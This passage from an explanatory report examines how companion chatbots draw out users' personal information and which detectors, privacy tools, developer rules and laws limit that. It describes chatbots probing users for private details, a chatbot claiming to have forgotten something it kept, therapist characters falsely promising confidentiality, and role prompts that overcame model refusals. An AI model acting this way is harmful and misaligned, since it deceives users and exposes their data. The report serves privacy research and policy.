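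ConvoSentinel's design suggests a way to check for probing while reading less of the conversation. Its first stage reads only the messages of the person who might be seeking information, and its second reads the surrounding conversation only when the first finds a request. Ai and colleagues list lower costs as an advantage of the system, which used 61.5% less text in its prompts than GPT-4 with two examples. A check on chatbots could leave out ConvoSentinel's third stage, which reads the whole conversation, and read the user's words only around a suspicious request. This would still expose some private facts, since chatbots often repeat what users have told them, and it might miss requests that make sense only in light of a much earlier session.

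Scoring a random tenth of sessions would also protect privacy, but it would make detection much slower. A test that requires eight scored sessions to detect a change would take about 80 sessions in total, or nearly three months at one session a day.

Some of the more accurate methods would require more personal data. The best detector in the study by Kumarage and colleagues relied on knowing the victim's personality. A company using it would have to give its users personality tests or infer their weaknesses from their conversations. A dishonest operator would find these profiles very useful, so a less accurate detector that didn't need them would be safer.

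## Which protections exist, and how well do they work?

Detecting a rise in probing would help the woman in Lancaster only if someone acted on it. She could refuse to answer, the developer could train its models not to pry, or a regulator could penalise the company. Most protections available today deal with what happens to her information after she has disclosed it, and few stop a chatbot from asking for it.

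### People who notice often answer anyway

Users' own caution gives them limited protection. In a trial at King's College London, Zhan and colleagues found that people often kept disclosing personal information even when they thought the chatbot was asking for too much, though some gave false or vague answers. The researchers compare this to the "privacy paradox", the gap between how worried people say they are about privacy and how they behave. Answering the chatbot's questions brings better advice immediately, while any harm may come years later from a company the user has never heard of.

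A warning that a chatbot asks a lot of questions may therefore tell users only what they already know. A warning might help more if it appeared just before they sent something and offered an easy alternative. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) tested such a warning on ten computer science students. When a student tried to send a message containing a name, email address, phone number, postal address, date of birth or US social security number, a panel listed these details and offered to replace each one with a label, a fake or, in some cases, something vaguer.

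The students did tasks such as summarising emails and searching contracts, first without the panel and then, one to four days later, with it. They didn't know the study was about privacy. Without the panel, eight of the ten showed no sign of thinking about privacy, and nobody anonymised anything or opened the privacy settings. With the panel, one student barely used the chatbot. Of the other nine, three anonymised everything the panel flagged, five anonymised some of it and one sent it all unchanged.

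The panel was designed to ignore other sensitive details, such as bank account numbers. Only one student tried to remove these. Four others noticed or suspected such details but did nothing about them, and seem to have relied on the panel to handle them. Another student stopped anonymising after turning off the chatbot's memory and opting out of training, so using one protection can also lead people to drop another.

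This evidence is encouraging but limited. All the students used the panel in their second session, so practice might explain part of the change, and the details they were protecting were invented. The panel also didn't look for health information, so it wouldn't have flagged the Lancaster woman's question about alcohol and her Crohn's medicine.

It is also unclear whether warnings keep working over time. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), by the same team, notes that studies of similar tools measured short-term awareness rather than lasting knowledge. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested live warnings in ChatGPT and Claude, cites research showing that people pay less and less attention to repeated security warnings. Someone who sees the same message every evening for three months may well stop reading it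 around the time she starts to confide more in the chatbot.

### Removing details before sending

Software can also edit a message before it leaves the user's computer. *Rescriber* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a browser extension that finds personal details and lets the user replace or generalise them. For example, someone who wants an itinerary for New York can change her exact address to "near Central Park". If she replaces a colleague's name with a placeholder, the extension restores the real name when it displays the reply.

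Twelve ChatGPT users tried the extension on one prepared prompt and one of their own. It reduced unnecessary disclosure in every prompt tested. The version using GPT-4o removed more of it than the version using a small model on the user's own computer, but users liked the two about equally. Running the model locally matters because sending every message to another company for checking creates a new privacy problem.

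Tools like this work better for a long pasted document than for a long relationship, because they check one message at a time, while a profile builds up from many messages that each look harmless. Removing names also leaves plenty of usable information, as the AgentDoxx study showed. A browser extension also can't edit what someone types into a companion app on their phone.

### Who controls the memory?

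OpenAI told users on its help pages in early 2026, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers." *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that users had directly requested only 4.64% of them. Dash and colleagues found a similar share, 4%, in a different set of memories.

Users can delete stored memories afterwards, but many don't know how. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 15 regular AI users a chatbot with conventional memory controls and asked them to deal with something they didn't want it to remember. Only three found the memory settings. Seven asked the chatbot to forget, and two deleted the conversation. Deleting a conversation may leave the stored memory in place, and a chatbot can say it has forgotten something when it hasn't.

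Major chatbots also offer temporary chats that don't add to memory, but users have to choose this mode before they start, so it is little help when a conversation about a recipe turns into one about the user's marriage.

Xu and colleagues built an alternative called FENCE, which follows standing rules set by the user. Users choose which categories of information to protect, and FENCE keeps any conversation containing them out of memory. To develop the categories, the researchers collected 179 incidents in which people had wanted an AI to forget something and sorted the information into 15 types. These include familiar ones, such as health and finances, and some that rarely appear in privacy laws, such as negative self-image and emotionally vulnerable disclosures.

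The same 15 people gave this version a higher median score for understanding what the system would remember and why (4.5, up from 3.5) and for trust in the system (4, up from 3). The new version didn't clearly reduce mental effort. People gave these ratings after a single session, so the results don't show whether they would keep their rules up to date or whether the system would have less about them in memory after a year.

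FENCE depends on recognising sensitive messages. On a test set of 1,300 messages, the small model it uses found 81.7% of the categories that human judges had assigned, and 31.8% of the categories it flagged were wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a larger model, found 94.4%, but a similar share of its flags were wrong. One flagged message protects the whole conversation, so misses matter most when a sensitive remark stands alone in a conversation about something else. Gradual elicitation would probably produce many such remarks. If a user made 40 of them, the small model would miss about seven, which would then get into memory.

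False alarms cause problems too. One participant pointed out that a fictional character's trauma could keep a whole writing project out of memory. The same person didn't want to lose months of unrelated context from a long-running chat because of one private remark.

Even perfect memory controls wouldn't stop a chatbot from asking for personal information, and the company can still have the transcript. Xu and colleagues explicitly leave out training, staff access and breaches of the company's servers. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators require memory that users can inspect and edit, and stop developers from burying these options in a settings menu. That would help people find the controls, but one participant in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a study of disabled people's use of chatbots, expected detailed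 controls to "probably be overwhelming", though they still wanted a way to make the chatbot forget health symptoms.

### Protections that invite disclosure

A privacy control can also lead people to reveal more. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, asked 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support to imagine a chatbot with privacy controls. Each person rated four of nine controls. About a third (116) said such controls, especially deletion, would let them share more fully and honestly. A similar number (121) doubted the controls would work as promised, and 40 said both.

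People were most willing to use chatbots that let them delete a conversation or their whole account. They gave the lowest ratings to processing conversations on the user's own device, though this can protect privacy much better. The odds of a higher rating for it were only a quarter of those for deleting a conversation. Many people didn't understand it, and one thought it meant continuing a conversation on another device. The ratings compare the controls with one another, so the low score doesn't show that people were unwilling to use a chatbot with on-device processing.

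These answers were about imaginary chatbots, but people who used a real one have said similar things. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), one participant explained, "It wouldn't remember anything so I YOLO'd and shared personal info". Being more open may be reasonable if a control works, but a control that doesn't work has the same effect as the false promises of confidentiality made by Character.AI's therapist characters. A dishonest operator might therefore benefit from a prominent delete button that removes a conversation only from the screen.

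### What developers tell their models

Developers can influence what chatbots ask, because they train the models. Anthropic published a constitution in January 2026 that sets out how its model Claude should behave. Operators may restrict or customise Claude, but they may not turn it against its users' basic interests. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help with illegal actions against users, including unauthorised data collection and privacy violations, regardless of an operator's instructions. It should also not encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's real interest.

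OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, forbids the company's models from steering users towards the models' own agenda, for instance through manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. Its privacy rules mainly cover users who ask for private information about other people. The ban on manipulation covers chatbots that ask their own users for private information, but only indirectly.

Both sets of rules would prohibit a chatbot from secretly building a file for a fraudster. They are less clear about a companion app whose terms mention data collection and whose character asks a few too many questions. The operator could argue that the user authorised the collection when she accepted the terms, and that she wanted a companion that would get to know her. A model that sees one conversation at a time would have difficulty telling whether this was true.

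There is also little public evidence about how well the rules work in this situation. In the King's College London trial, giving the models a role such as investigator overcame their refusals, but those were older models from other companies. This may work less well on current models, but an operator can still run an openly available model, and no company's rules can then stop the operator.

Platforms that publish other people's chatbots can review them and remove the bad ones, but OpenAI evidently didn't check thoroughly that the chatbots in its store followed its written rules. *Tracking Conversations* describes audits that found some outside services connected to these custom chatbots collected data that OpenAI prohibits and could track people from one chatbot to another. For more than 37% of the chatbots, auditors couldn't properly match the data sent with what the privacy policies disclosed.

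Limits on storage vary even more. Zhan and colleagues studied six romantic AI platforms and found that Nomi promised to delete data immediately and permanently, while Grok put deletion requests in a queue. Replika gave detailed retention periods but no deadline for acting on a deletion request. Most of the platforms otherwise kept data for as long as they considered necessary or the law required. Users have no practical way to check whether platforms follow these policies.

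### What the law covers

Laws that apply to companion chatbots differ in which part of the problem they address.

| Law or order | Asking for personal information | Storing it | Selling or sharing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | In principle | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act's ban on manipulation | Only if it is manipulative and likely to cause significant harm | No | No |
| California's SB 243 | No | No | No |
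| Utah's HB 452 | No | Largely no | Yes, for mental-health chatbots |
| Federal Trade Commission's 2025 orders | Companies must answer questions | Companies must answer questions | Companies must answer questions |

The GDPR is the broadest of the existing protections. Its data minimisation principle limits companies to the personal data they need for a stated purpose, so a chatbot that asks for the name of a user's employer during a chat about recipes could violate it. The principle is harder to apply to a companion app, because its maker can say that the app's purpose is to get to know the user.

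Regulators don't seem to have tested yet whether data protection law limits how chatbots draw out personal information. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data in February 2023 and fined its maker, Luka, €5 million in 2025. It found that Luka hadn't identified a valid legal basis for using people's data, that the privacy policy was inadequate, and that the app had no age check although Luka claimed to exclude minors. None of these findings concerned how much Replika's characters asked users about themselves.

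In July 2026 the Garante published a preliminary decision against Character.AI over similar failings. The AI Accountability Lab knows of no other GDPR cases against companion apps. It studied five apps and found that only Replika had appointed the EU representative the law requires, and that four named the law of a US state or Singapore in their terms or policies. The lab takes this as a sign that the fine hasn't deterred other companies. But with so few cases, they may not expect anyone to enforce the law against them.

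The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. The person must also make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that invents a reason for needing someone's password could well meet this test. Drawing out information gradually fits the test poorly, because each question is mild and the harm may come much later, from someone who bought or stole the record of the conversations.

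The Act also requires companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI. The AI Accountability Lab found that companion apps did this with an unchanging notice, shown at sign-up and below the conversation. It doubts that such a notice has much effect over months of use and suggests reminders based on time or how intensely people are messaging. But most people who confide in a companion already know it is a machine. All 17 people Ma and colleagues interviewed about their AI romances had loosened their privacy boundaries anyway.

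In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots work. The FTC asked how the companies make money from engagement and how they use or share what people tell the chatbots, information outside auditors lack. But the orders were part of a study and didn't forbid anything. The agency's earlier study of social media companies took nearly four years to produce a report.

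The FTC can also punish companies that break their promises. In 2023 it made BetterHelp, an online counselling service, pay $7.8 million for sharing people's health data with advertisers after promising to keep it private. The maker of a companion app might face a similar case if it promised confidentiality and then sold the transcripts. The case would be harder to bring if only a character in the app had made the promise.

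California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, deals mainly with suicide and the protection of minors. Companies must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and must tell users that a companion is artificial if users could reasonably mistake it for a human. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. An earlier draft also restricted rewards that encourage excessive use. Legislators removed that restriction, which might have reduced one incentive to keep people confiding. The final law does not directly limit personal questions or the storage or sale of personal information.

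Utah's law, HB 452, is narrower but does more for privacy. It bars companies that offer mental-health chatbots from selling or sharing what users write, with some exceptions, and from using it to choose adverts. The law applies only if the chatbot's maker presents it as able to provide therapy, or if a reasonable person would think it could. Character.AI's therapist characters might qualify, but a girlfriend character on the same service probably wouldn't, even if its transcripts would reveal just as much to someone buying the company.

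Other states' laws also focus on therapy and disclosure. According to Kwesi and colleagues, Illinois and Nevada now prohibit AI from treating mental-health problems, and New York requires companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to an AI. These laws do little about general-purpose chatbots, although 74.3% of the people in Kwesi and colleagues' study used ChatGPT for emotional support.

State laws may not last, either. In March 2026 the Trump administration proposed that federal law override state AI laws, in a policy framework that relied on parents to manage children's account settings. California responded ten days later with an executive order that put more responsibility on companies. Kwesi and colleagues think their results favour California's approach, because many of their participants didn't understand the settings they would have to manage. This is a fair argument against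 relying on settings, but their study didn't compare the two policies.

### Can someone consent to a relationship in advance?

Most of these companies rely at least partly on consent, which users give when they sign up. Zhan and colleagues argue that this is the wrong moment, because a new user hasn't yet formed any attachment and can't know what she will later want to confide. Several platforms also treat continued use as acceptance of new terms. Grok's terms let the company announce a change just by updating the date at the top of the document.

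They also object that some uses can't be undone. If a user opts out of training in the sixth month, the company can exclude her future messages, but it can't easily remove what a model has already learned from the earlier ones.

One option is to ask users for consent again, perhaps every three months or when they first mention their health. They would then know roughly what they had been sharing. But they might also be less free to refuse than at the start, because someone who has grown attached to an AI partner will probably click on whatever keeps the partner talking. Frequent requests would also become as easy to ignore as frequent warnings.

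Defenders of consent could reply that nobody starting a friendship or a course of therapy knows what they will end up saying, and we don't consider those relationships invalid. The comparison with therapy is a good one, but a patient doesn't have to foresee every disclosure because her therapist has a duty of confidentiality that covers all of them. If companion apps had a similar duty, it would matter much less that users agreed to the terms too early. Without one, users have to rely on those terms for nearly all their protection.

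### Rules on what a chatbot may infer

Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, thinks privacy law focuses too much on data collection. In *AI companions are coming. Privacy rules are not ready* (2026), he argues that a chatbot may infer that a user is lonely or easy to manipulate from her tone and the subjects she returns to, even if she never says so. Her consent to the collection of her words is little evidence that she would accept that inference. He therefore wants regulators to ask whether a system drew sensitive inferences, whether it needed them, and whether it used them to influence the user's behaviour.

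These questions distinguish cases that rules on collection treat the same way. If the Lancaster woman names only her medicine, a chatbot has to infer something about her illness to tell her whether she can drink alcohol, but it doesn't need that inference to choose an advert or decide when to offer her a subscription.

The EU's Court of Justice already ruled in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation gets the same special protection as information that states it. Enforcement is harder because a language model draws inferences constantly while it writes, usually without leaving a separate record of them. An inspector could realistically check only the inferences that a company stores, such as memory entries and advertising profiles, and what the company does with them.

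One objection to strict limits is that they would take away what people like about these products. In the study by Kwesi and colleagues, 114 participants valued a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. One compared using a chatbot without memory to seeing a new therapist every time. A companion that couldn't infer sadness from a short, flat reply would also be worse company.

Chesterman isn't calling for a ban on companions, and users who want a companion to remember things don't necessarily want it to use every memory all the time. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of companion users, one user's character abandoned a life-or-death role-play scene to comfort them about a fear of thunder it remembered. Another user complained that a companion "cannot tell which memories fit which moment". Limiting when a companion uses what it knows might make it better company.

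A complete ban on sensitive inferences would be a mistake. California's SB 243 requires companies to respond when users express suicidal thoughts, and people often express them indirectly. A companion chatbot has to infer that a user is in danger before it can direct them to help. A workable rule would have to allow that inference but stop the company from selling it or using it to keep the user subscribed.
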